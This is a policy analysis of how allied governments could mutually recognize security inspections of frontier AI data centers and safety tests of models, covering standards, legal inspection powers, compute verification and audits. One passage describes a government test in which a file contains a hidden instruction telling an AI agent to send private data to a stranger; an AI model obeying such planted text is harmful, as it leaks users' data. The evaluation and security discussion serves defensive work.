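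In August 2025 the United States and the European Union published a joint statement on trade as a framework for a wider agreement (European Commission, *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework*, 2025). The EU said it planned to buy $40 billion of American AI chips. It also planned to work with Washington to adopt "technology security requirements in line with those of the United States" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments*, 2025), to keep technology from leaking to countries of concern.

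The US-EU trade framework includes a clause to align European requirements with American ones. Nextgov/FCW's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025) describes this alignment as a condition of access to sensitive technology. The clause does not commit Washington to accepting European inspections once the requirements match. The American requirements were also hard to identify, because BIS had announced three months earlier that it would not enforce its own data-center conditions.

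In their joint statement, the EU and US also agreed to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *EU and US publish joint statement on framework for trade negotiations*. In the meantime, American assessment bodies could check radio equipment, such as wireless routers, against EU cybersecurity rules under a 1998 agreement. The EU had listed four American bodies for this work by October 31, 2025, according to *The European Union and the United States announced a trade framework agreement* by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute.

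Work on the tariff cuts moved faster than work on the cybersecurity agreement. The European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on the tariff cuts on May 20, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission welcomes political agreement on implementation of EU-US trade deal*, 2026). The day before, the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) had described an "urgent need to start working" on the cybersecurity agreement, which suggests that little progress had been made in nine months. In June it proposed a phased approach that would start with products, jointly compare requirements where standards differ, and accept test results in defined categories.

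Starting with products makes sense because laboratories on either side of the Atlantic can test a router, but it would leave data centers until much later, if negotiators reached them at all. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and BusinessEurope's *Joint Statement* (2026) welcomed the trade framework's implementation and called the framework a platform for removing the remaining barriers.

### What the standards miss at an AI training site

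Even if allies accepted each other's certificates, those certificates would leave out much of what makes an AI data center valuable. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, published *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. The paper compared the design of a site that trains frontier models with widely used standards, including NIST 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and the Cloud Security Alliance's control matrices. It found many of the existing controls sound and even foundational, but concluded that the standards were not designed for AI training.

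The first difference is where network traffic flows. In an ordinary data center, security staff monitor the data that enters and leaves, and divide the internal network into segments with checkpoints between them. Training spreads one model across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so most traffic stays inside. A device that examined every message would slow training badly, and the internal networks of AI chips often have no place to put one. An auditor who confirms that a data center monitors its network may therefore be checking only the traffic that enters and leaves, while the model's weights move between chips unmonitored.

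The management network is a more attractive target than most individual servers. Each server has a small separate computer, called a baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart the server, update its software and change its settings remotely. The controller works even when the server's main operating system is off. An intruder who takes over the system that directs these controllers could spread across the whole cluster. The foundation recommends that operators isolate the management network and protect it as strictly as their most sensitive systems.

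Firmware, the software built into chips, network cards and switches, runs underneath the operating system. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, ranks threats to firmware among the most significant. Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. Buyers have limited power to demand more secure firmware because few companies make the hardware. IAPS adds that AI data centers depend on some components manufactured in China and recommends that governments map those dependencies. An inspector could not detect malicious firmware by checking serial numbers.

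Checkpoints are portable copies of a model saved during training. Operators need them because hardware in a large cluster fails often, and without them training would have to start again. An operator may guard the finished weights carefully but keep dozens of nearly finished versions in general storage, where maintenance staff and backup software can reach them. According to the foundation, existing standards do not adequately cover access to these files or their protection from alteration.

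Operators who suspect an intruder also have a reason to wait for better evidence, because disconnecting the cluster could waste a lot of expensive computing time. The foundation wants response plans written in advance for stolen weights, poisoned checkpoints and sabotaged training data. It also observes that, outside classified sites, data-center standards rarely address emanations, the faint electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off.

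The foundation studied sites with one owner and one tenant, but Sines houses several companies. According to Guo and Tomlinson, tenants at a shared site want their data kept private, model owners want their weights kept safe, and the operator has to protect itself against the software of both. If the operator does not properly clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data. A company may also train a model across several sites linked by dedicated cables, as Microsoft does. Inspectors in Portugal could then approve Sines while a weakness at a site in another country exposed the same model.

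Any certificate can go out of date. Guo and Tomlinson point out that conventional audits record a site at one moment, while the models, data and software at an AI site change continually. They recommend designing sites so that monitoring systems produce compliance results in real time, which they think would build trust among users, operators and exporters. In principle, two allied governments could watch the same results and need fewer visits to each other's sites. However, they would have to protect the feed from tampering, and anyone who broke into it would get a current list of the site's faults.

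### From security levels to a standard

In 2024 the American research organization RAND published a report on protecting model weights that gave the field a vocabulary for describing how much security is enough. The report identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report. RAND assessed which attacks different attackers could carry out and defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

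| Level | Attacks it should stop | Approximate resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber powers | A hundred experts, a year, $10 million |
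| SL5 | Those powers' top-priority operations | A thousand experts, several years, $1 billion |

The levels describe outcomes, which is useful for setting goals but makes inspection difficult, because an inspector cannot observe whether a data center would withstand a billion-dollar operation. RAND suggested benchmarks for each level, but two assessors would need much more detailed requirements to reach the same verdict on the same site.

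The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, has tried to supply them for the top level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a preliminary version of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore mainly covers measures that take years to arrange, such as those involving buildings and chip design. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the task force notes that they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

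The task force wrote the standard as an overlay on NIST 800-53, meaning that it adds to or adapts the controls in that catalog. An assessor who knows the catalog has to learn only the differences. The related *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from the US Defense Department's standard for cloud services that hold secret information, which includes FedRAMP High.

Under the draft, a company would develop and train its most valuable models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves" inside that network, where only approved and signed software could run. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop anyone from copying the weights quickly, even if other defenses failed. Larger transfers between enclaves would use encrypted storage devices. An inspector could test the physical limit more easily than the American condition of January 2025, which relied on a policy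 about what an interface needs.

The draft requires each enclave to be in one building, which is hard to reconcile with training across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may make such training infeasible, and they leave open whether long-distance links can be secured against a determined state. They also find current chips inadequate. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depends partly on the server's main processor. A data center that answers queries from the public needs outside connections to operate, so even a very secure one would need a different standard.

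Allies would have trouble using the draft as it stands. Its building rules come from ICD 705, the American standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence, and other parts rely on guidance from the National Security Agency. Foreign inspectors could follow the published documents but might need American help with the rest. More seriously, the accrediting authority is the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. That may be sensible for a company that wants to get started, but an allied government would be relying on the company's assessment of its own security, so a recognized version would need outside assessors. The draft also replaces government clearances with private vetting and leaves open whether that would be enough.

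In a joint draft analysis of July 2026, NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) acknowledge that established standards for AI data-center security are lacking. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, the building, power and cooling, staff and supply chain to a related project. The comment period closed on September 25. For a July workshop, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for a full data-center standard. SL3 would protect less than SL5, but many more sites could meet it.

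NIST is also writing overlays for AI systems generally. In May an official expected a cybersecurity profile for AI and guidance on the overlays to appear over the summer, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation supports this approach but wants NIST to extend it to AI hardware and networks. The approach would also suit allies, because Japan already uses part of NIST 800-53 and governments could agree on a short AI supplement without first merging their cloud schemes.

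### Who may enter the building

A better checklist is of little use if the host country's inspectors cannot enter the data center. Under the schemes above, providers let assessors in because they want a certificate. To carry out an inspection that the operator does not want, the host country needs a law that gives its inspectors the right to enter.

The main EU law on data-center security is the NIS2 directive of 2022, which covers cloud providers and companies that offer data-center services. They must manage risks to their networks, suppliers, staff access and physical surroundings, and report significant incidents. National authorities can carry out on-site inspections of the large ones, including random checks, even if no incident has occurred. They can also order security audits, scan systems for weaknesses and demand documents. The maximum fine for the most important companies is at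 least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

NIS2 places a cloud or data-center provider under the member state where it has its main EU establishment, normally where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. The data center itself may be in a different state. Portugal would supervise a Portuguese company that runs the building at Sines. If Microsoft makes its European security decisions in Ireland, the Irish authority supervises Microsoft's cloud service, even on servers in Portugal. A British company with no EU establishment has to appoint a representative in a member state where it offers services, and that state supervises it.

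When the supervising authority is in another country, it can ask the host country's authority for help. If the Irish authority asked, the Portuguese authority could inspect the systems on its territory within the limits of the request. It could refuse if, for example, it lacked the power or the work would be out of proportion to its resources. The two authorities can also act together. This arrangement is closer to an agreement on host inspections than any of the cloud certificates are, but it depends on both countries applying the same directive. It does not include American inspectors, and Portugal would need a separate legal basis to send them a confidential report.

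NIS2's definition of data-center services excludes sites that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. A frontier AI developer that trained models in its own building and sold no computing power might therefore escape inspection as a data-center provider, unless another of its activities brought it under the directive. Even where the directive applies, authorities can inspect only for cybersecurity and have no general power to find out what a model can do.

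The Commission's proposed amendments would let a company obtain a certificate for its overall "cyber posture". Authorities could not then impose extra audits for the requirements the certificate covered, as Taylor Wessing explains. This would spare companies duplicate checks. But an ally that had agreed to rely on Portuguese government inspections might find that a private certifier had done most of the inspecting.

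Britain's rules date from 2018, when the country still applied EU law. Inspectors can enter a regulated company's business premises at any reasonable time if they have grounds to think it would help an inspection. They can copy documents, question people and run tests. The regulations covered cloud providers, which the Information Commissioner supervises, but not data centers as such. The government named data centers critical national infrastructure in September 2024, but that designation does not itself allow anyone to enter them.

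The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, was meant to fill that gap. As introduced, it covered data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner, and gave Ofcom, the communications regulator, a role in supervising them. A frontier training site uses far more power than either threshold, so British inspectors could enter one even if an AI company had built it for its own use. Inspectors relying on NIS2 might first have to argue about whether such a site fits the definition.

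## Safety inspections and tests of frontier models

In a safety inspection of a data center, inspectors would try to establish how many AI chips the site holds, whether anyone has used them for a large training run, which model is running, and whether its developer has done the required tests. A legal right to enter would let them count the chips, but the other answers depend mostly on records, on hardware that engineers have not yet perfected, and on tests that do not require a visit.

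### What inspectors could check at a site

Inspectors can count chips without new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that they also install cameras to confirm that declared chips stay in the building. A chip could instead prove its location remotely by answering signals from several servers quickly enough to show how far away it is. But it would need a secret key to identify itself, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Chips would probably have to become more secure before governments could rely on this method.

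A training run is harder to confirm, because it uses the same chips as other work and may end before the inspector arrives. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and a well-run job achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. The first building at Sines, with the equivalent of 32,000 H100s, could therefore train a model past the threshold in about nine days.

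Inspectors need evidence of what the chips did between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by readiness. Cloud providers' billing records are usable now and show which chips a customer had, for how long, and how the chips were connected. But each provider sees only its own customers, and a company that trains in its own building may have no bills. Power meters are also in place, but they cannot distinguish training from a climate simulation, and no published study reports their false-alarm rate. Software that classifies jobs by their use of power, networks and memory has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

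A method called compute accounting would combine such evidence. The operator keeps a register of every job, and inspectors rerun a sample to check its accuracy. They then work out whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for an undeclared training run. On the assumptions above, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million H100-hours, which is 30 percent of a month's capacity at Sines but 2.5 percent of a year's. To rule out a run spread over a year, inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 97 percent of the chips' time. They would also have to do the reruns on a computer that both they and the developer trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

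Chips could eventually keep a reliable count of their own operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them for debugging, and a determined operator could probably falsify the readings through the chip's firmware. One proposed replacement is a sealed processor beside each AI chip that monitors that chip's instructions and data. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough.

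At a site meant only for serving finished models, inspectors could check for a physical limit on how fast groups of chips exchange data. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data needed for training across many groups. Inspectors would have to monitor the wiring but would not need to see anyone's code.

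*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six possible layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Governments could use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence with relatively little preparation, but how well these work depends on how many employees know of a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues think operators could probably get around the technical layers until research advances.

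Both papers assume that a government may be trying to hide a violation, and Scher and Thiergart have the United States and China in mind. Allies would have an easier task if they worried mainly about companies. Portuguese inspectors with the power to demand billing records and question staff could catch a careless operator at Sines and many dishonest ones. But they could not give the same assurance to a partner that distrusted the Portuguese government.

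To identify the model that is running, an inspector could compare cryptographic fingerprints, short codes computed from the weights. Matching fingerprints show that two files are identical, but the inspector also needs proof that the chips are running that file. Trusted execution environments, protected areas in which a chip runs only approved code, could provide this proof, and Nvidia already offers a version. Scher and Thiergart expect basic forms of this check to become available soon, but doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Any update to the weights changes the fingerprint, so the developer would have to register each version.

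| Question | What inspectors could use now | What still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are present? | A visit, a count and cameras | Secure remote proof of location |
| Did a large training run take place? | Billing records, power meters and interviews | Tamper-resistant metering and a trusted place to rerun jobs |
| Which model is running? | The operator's records and file fingerprints | Proof from the chip that holds up against a state |
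| Did the developer do the required tests? | The developer's records, interviews and repeat tests | Tests that reliably predict how a model will behave |

### Inspecting a building and testing a model

One model can run in dozens of data centers. If Microsoft served a model from Sines, Portugal, as well as from Dublin and Virginia, a chip count at Sines would cover only that site, but a test of the model would apply to every copy if the copies and the safeguards around them were the same. A government institute in London could run the test over the internet, and Portugal would have no advantage in testing the model from having some of the chips on its territory.

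Allies would therefore need separate arrangements for buildings and models. The host state is the natural choice to inspect a building because its law can compel access. The best government to test a model is one with skilled staff and the developer's cooperation, and it may have no data center of its own. Inspectors visiting a data center can confirm that the model running there is the one the institute tested. They might also discover a more capable model that the company uses only internally, which a test of the public version would miss.

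Good security can make a model easier to monitor. Scher and Thiergart suggest preventing a model's weights from leaving a data center and then monitoring that data center closely. If the weights existed nowhere else, this would cover every copy. It would not work for most commercial models, because companies run them at many sites to serve customers quickly.

### Joint tests by government institutes

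The closest evidence on whether two governments' tests agree comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are public bodies that test advanced models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network had published three joint exercises by October 2026.

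| Exercise | Participants | Models tested | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Led by the United States, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages |
| Languages, June 2025 | Singapore (lead), Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | More than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, testing safeguards |
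| Agents, July 2025 | The same nine, led by Singapore and Britain | Unnamed | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks |

The United States was absent from the two later exercises, although the third used a version of one benchmark that CAISI, the American institute, had prepared.

The third exercise tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. It reveals the most about testing methods because the participants deliberately varied theirs. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

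In the tests on fraud and data leaks, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. Human annotators marked each response as a pass or a fail, and two other AI models judged the same responses. The annotators judged that the larger model behaved safely in about 46 percent of tasks and the smaller one in about 23 percent.

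The results depended heavily on who marked the tests. One AI judge disagreed with the human annotators in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI judges were usually more lenient. When an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask for clarification, the annotators recorded a fail because it had partly complied, but some of the AI judges recorded a pass. The annotators also disagreed with one another, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without anonymizing it. If Britain used human annotators and Canada used an AI judge, the two governments could report different pass rates for identical behavior.

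Chance would add to the difference. Suppose two governments each drew a separate sample of 156 similar tasks for a model that passes 46 percent of the time. Even with the same graders, their results could differ by 10 percentage points. A rule requiring a 50 percent pass rate would then produce conflicting verdicts on many models near that threshold.

In the cybersecurity tests, Britain, Australia and the European Commission's AI Office gave two models 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from the benchmark Cybench and 79 tasks from another, Intercode. The testers started from the same settings and changed one at a time. Most changes mattered less than they expected. Rewording the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools had no significant effect on the success rate. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, barely helped. Raising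 the temperature, which controls how random the output is, made one model worse and didn't affect the other. The choice of benchmark mattered most, with both models doing far worse on Cybench than on Intercode.

The number of attempts can also change a test's result. One model solved 49 percent of the Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 57 percent. If a model succeeds at a task one time in five, a government that tries once will probably report that the model cannot do it, while a government that tries ten times has an 89 percent chance of seeing at least one success, so the two could honestly report different results. An agreement to recognize test results would have to specify the benchmark, the scoring method and the number of attempts, but this evidence suggests it could leave the exact wording of the instructions to each tester.

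In these exercises, Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks for everyone, and the cybersecurity testers agreed on their settings beforehand, so they were not blind comparisons of verdicts that two institutes reached separately on the same model. The participants wanted to improve their methods, not to approve or reject models. The results are therefore better evidence of where governments' tests could diverge than of how often they would.

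Taking part in the exercises also does not prove that an institute can test a model alone. Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes ran the models in every exercise. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Canada translated prompts, annotated responses and analyzed results, but there is no record that it ran a model in any exercise. It may have lacked the means or agreed to specialize, and a government that planned to rely on Canadian tests would want to find out which.

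Britain may be in a position to do so. On October 13, 2026 it renewed its AI security partnership with Canada, first announced in May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will work on "interoperable standards to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". They will share information, using Five Eyes intelligence channels for sensitive reports, and hold regular exchanges on evaluation methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

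The partners have made recognition an explicit aim, but the announcement does not commit either government to accept the other's tests, and it does not mention data centers. Staff exchanges could help the two institutes develop common practices, as joint training did for medicines inspectors. Coordinated evaluations would be more useful if the institutes sometimes tested the same model without seeing each other's results.

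### European duties and American promises

Inspectors also need legal duties they can enforce. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which normally include those above the 10^25 threshold, must evaluate them and try to provoke dangerous behavior. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The cybersecurity duty could apply to a data center such as Sines if a company kept one of these models there.

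The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, which can demand documents and other information from a developer. If these are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can request access to the model and its source code. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this enforcement.

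The Act's provisions on general-purpose models do not give the AI Office an express right to enter a data center. The office has wider powers over an application that a developer builds on its own model, which can include entering business premises. Only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, so Portuguese inspectors could not enforce them at Sines on their own initiative. The threshold depends on figures that developers supply, and Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check such figures.

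The United States relies mainly on promises from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers each company should have: controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the work. Microsoft, the tenant at Sines, is not one of the six companies.

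The accord creates no new legal requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. The June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity is also voluntary. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) explain in *New AI Executive Order* that it provides for government review of certain frontier models before release.

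The companies have since agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Each will have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aims to hold a board committee meeting by then. The companies set no date for finishing the audits.

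An auditor may therefore start work a month before there is a standard to audit against, and then have to apply one that its client wrote. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually solve this problem. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a working auditor, calls for rules on auditors as well. Without such rules, careful firms may lose business to those that do less work for a lower price. The writer has a commercial interest in the rules, but the concern is reasonable when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

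### What the EU could accept from an American auditor

The AI Office could use an American auditor's report as evidence. It can require a developer to provide the information it needs to assess compliance, probably including the report. If the auditor recorded the exact version of the model, the tasks, the number of attempts and how the results were scored, European officials could rely on those findings and concentrate on what the auditor left out.

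The office could not treat the auditor's approval as proof of compliance. The auditor would have checked a company's internal controls, which may not match the duties in the AI Act, and the Act leaves the decision on compliance to the Commission. The office would also have difficulty appointing the auditor as its own expert, because the Act requires such experts to be independent of AI developers and this auditor would be working for one.

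Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, assessment bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU can do the work of the EU's "notified bodies" if they meet the same requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The Act's preamble encourages the Commission to seek mutual recognition agreements for this purpose. But notified bodies assess certain high-risk AI systems, such as some facial recognition systems, before companies put them on the market. They do not approve general-purpose models, so even if the United States and the EU made such an agreement, an American auditor could not use it to clear a frontier model.

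The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models offers a more practical opportunity. Developers that follow its chapter on safety and security agree, with some exceptions, to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. A developer could hire one firm for both this testing and the audit under the American accord. The firm would test the model once and write one report to satisfy both, much as inspectors check a repair station against American and European requirements in one visit. The Commission would still decide whether the evaluator was qualified and the tests were adequate.

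American recognition of European evaluations would have little legal effect for now, because the accord imposes no requirement that such an evaluation could satisfy. American officials could read an evaluation but would have no approval to grant based on it.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Two audit reports can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a report deserves.

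At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-3, they would take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organizationally feasible and want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund research and early trials.

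Allied governments could use the levels as a common way to state what they will accept. For example, the AI Office could give an AAL-2 report considerable weight but repeat the main tests if it received an AAL-1 report. The White House accord, as Mascellino describes it, does not specify how thorough an audit must be, so two signatories could each meet the commitment with audits that differ greatly in value.

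Brundage and colleagues would have audits include the security of computing hardware and the models a company uses only internally, so such an audit could cover much of what a data-center inspector wants to know. Findings can go out of date within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues propose that they lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and that new reviews follow major releases and serious incidents.

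The paper also proposes an accreditation program that would certify audit firms for particular kinds of work. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke a firm's accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and might gain from more demand for audits. But an allied government could assess one oversight body far more easily than every firm that an AI company might hire.

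AAL-4 would probably not be feasible until hardware improves. An auditor who cannot account for nearly all of a company's chip time cannot rule out a hidden training run, however many documents the company provides.

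## What the precedents imply for an AI data-center agreement

Allied governments could assemble most of an inspection agreement for AI data centers from existing arrangements. The table compares these arrangements by which standard the inspectors apply, who judges the inspectors, what the accepting state learns, and how that state can stop accepting the results.

| Arrangement | Standard | Who judges the inspectors | What the accepting state receives | How it can withdraw |
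|---|---|---|---|---|
| US data-center conditions of January 2025 | American, specific to AI, never in force in practice | BIS, which accepted only American-approved assessors | Operators' reports and a yearly attestation, with a right to visit | Ends the operator's trusted status |
| Aviation repair stations | Each side's own rules plus a short list of extra conditions | Partner authorities, through yearly samples and audits | A recommendation, with access to the files | Suspends one national authority if a correction plan fails |
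| Medicine factories | Comparable but not identical rules | European peer auditors, whom the FDA may observe | A full inspection report | Suspends one national authority, with written reasons |
| Common Criteria (worldwide) | Shared criteria, with joint profiles for some products | Experts from other members, at least every five years | A certificate and a summary | Can decline, because recognition is not legally binding |
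| Facility clearances | National rules that give substantially the same protection | Each government vouches for its own authority | One page of ticked boxes | Stops sending secrets to the site |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificates | A common standard whose scope the company chooses | Accreditation bodies that examine one another | A certificate | Stops accepting the certificate |
| Joint tests of AI models | Settings agreed for each exercise | Nobody | Shared results | Has nothing to withdraw |

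Medicines regulators offer the best model for sharing information. A summary is enough under Common Criteria because a government can buy the product and test it itself, but American officials could not buy a second Sines data center to test. Clearances need only a single page because each government holds the other's secrets, whereas Portugal probably has nothing as valuable as frontier model weights in an American data center. American officials would therefore want the full inspection report. The report would list the site's weaknesses, so Portugal could let a few cleared American officials read it in Lisbon instead of sending copies to every partner.

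Negotiators could add sample visits, as in aviation; regular peer assessment, as in Common Criteria; and a division of decisions between the host and the accepting state, as in the clearance system.

### Trust in rules, competence and motives

A government that accepts a foreign inspection trusts its partner's rules, its inspectors' competence and its motives, and may have good reason to trust only some of these. *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) describes mutual recognition as always "managed". Governments agree to it under conditions, and networks of officials monitor whether each side still meets them. *Managed Mutual Recognition*, Nicolaïdis's study of professional services, identifies four features that vary between agreements: the conditions a partner has to meet beforehand, how automatic acceptance is, how much access it brings, and what safeguards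 remain afterward. Negotiators can relax one of these if they tighten another.

Rates of automatic acceptance can vary widely by profession, even between close neighbors. Under EU rules on professional qualifications, a country could require supervised practice or a test if a foreign applicant's training differed substantially from its own. In the early 1990s, acceptance between Britain and Ireland was automatic for 96 percent of solicitors but only a third of secondary-school teachers. Allies could likewise accept findings about fences and guards automatically but add their own test for the management network.

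Rules are the easiest of the three to assess, because officials can read them. Nicolaidis and Shaffer distinguish between a standard and the procedure for checking that someone meets it. Governments can harmonize standards, but without a world inspection agency, they must either do the checking themselves or recognize someone else's. In the simplest kind of agreement, each country keeps its own standard and its partner's assessors learn to apply it. This can be expensive, because the assessors must learn several rulebooks and companies pay for overlapping tests. By 2004 the European Commission had concluded that such agreements were unattainable and favored equivalent or common standards.

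That conclusion seems too strong for repair stations, where inspectors need to learn only a short list of foreign requirements. It fits a group of five allies better than a pair, because Portuguese inspectors could manage one extra American list, but learning four different lists would probably take more work than it saved.

A partner country's competence to carry out inspections is harder to judge than its rules. When negotiating the transatlantic agreement of 1998, European officials doubted that American regulators could guarantee the quality of their testing laboratories, because the United States had no coordinated system for accrediting them. NIST responded by creating a program to oversee the laboratories. The EU also insisted that governments make the final commitments even where private bodies did the testing. Allies could raise both concerns about data centers today, since the United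 States has no inspectorate for them and relies heavily on private assessors.

A host can have good rules and skilled inspectors and still want to withhold information. In another case that Nicolaidis and Shaffer discuss, European privacy officials examined BBB OnLine, a private American certifier, before agreeing to the Safe Harbor arrangement for personal data. They became comfortable with private oversight because the US Federal Trade Commission could enforce the companies' promises. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement, partly because American authorities could get broad access to the data, a problem that a better certifier would not have solved. If allies worry about a host government's own access to a data center, they likewise need a promise from that government and a political judgment about whether it will keep it.

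*Trust and Mutual Recognition in the Services Directive* says that scholars usually treat trust as a precondition for mutual recognition, but that common legislation can create it. Allies that write a checklist together could therefore build some of the trust they need, at least in each other's rules and competence.

The number of members matters too. The EU's law on services ended up without mutual recognition, which had once seemed the obvious way to open those markets. Nicolaïdis and Schmidt (2007) blame a first draft that ignored the EU's experience with managed recognition. They also blame the admission of new members, which had changed the politics. An agreement on data centers would have a better chance if it began with a few states and admitted others one at a time.

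### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that five allied states each host eight frontier data centers. If every state inspects all 40 sites once a year, they carry out 200 inspections. If each state instead inspects its own eight sites and 10 percent of the 32 sites abroad, the total falls to 56, with 40 inspections at home and 16 abroad.

Recognition saves less if fewer governments would otherwise have inspected abroad. If only the United States sent teams to other countries, the five states would carry out 72 inspections a year without recognition and about 43 with it. At $0.5 million per inspection, recognition would save about $14 million a year, compared with $72 million if every state would otherwise have inspected every site. The allies would also have to pay for audits of each other's inspectorates. Saving money might therefore be a weak reason for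 an agreement, and the shortage of qualified inspectors might be a better one.

Fewer inspections also let more faults through. Suppose 5 percent of sites have a serious fault, the host's inspectors miss 20 percent of such faults, and the accepting state's inspectors miss 10 percent. If only the host inspects, the chance that a site has an undetected fault is

0.05 × 0.20 = 1 percent.

If the accepting state inspects as well, and its misses are independent of the host's, the chance is

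0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.1 percent.

Dropping the second inspection therefore raises the chance of an undetected fault by 0.9 percentage points. It saves $0.5 million, so it is financially worthwhile only if the average loss from an undetected fault is below about $56 million ($0.5 million ÷ 0.009). This threshold changes a lot when the assumptions change.

| Assumption changed | Extra chance of an undetected fault | Dropping the second inspection pays if the average loss is below |
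|---|---|---|
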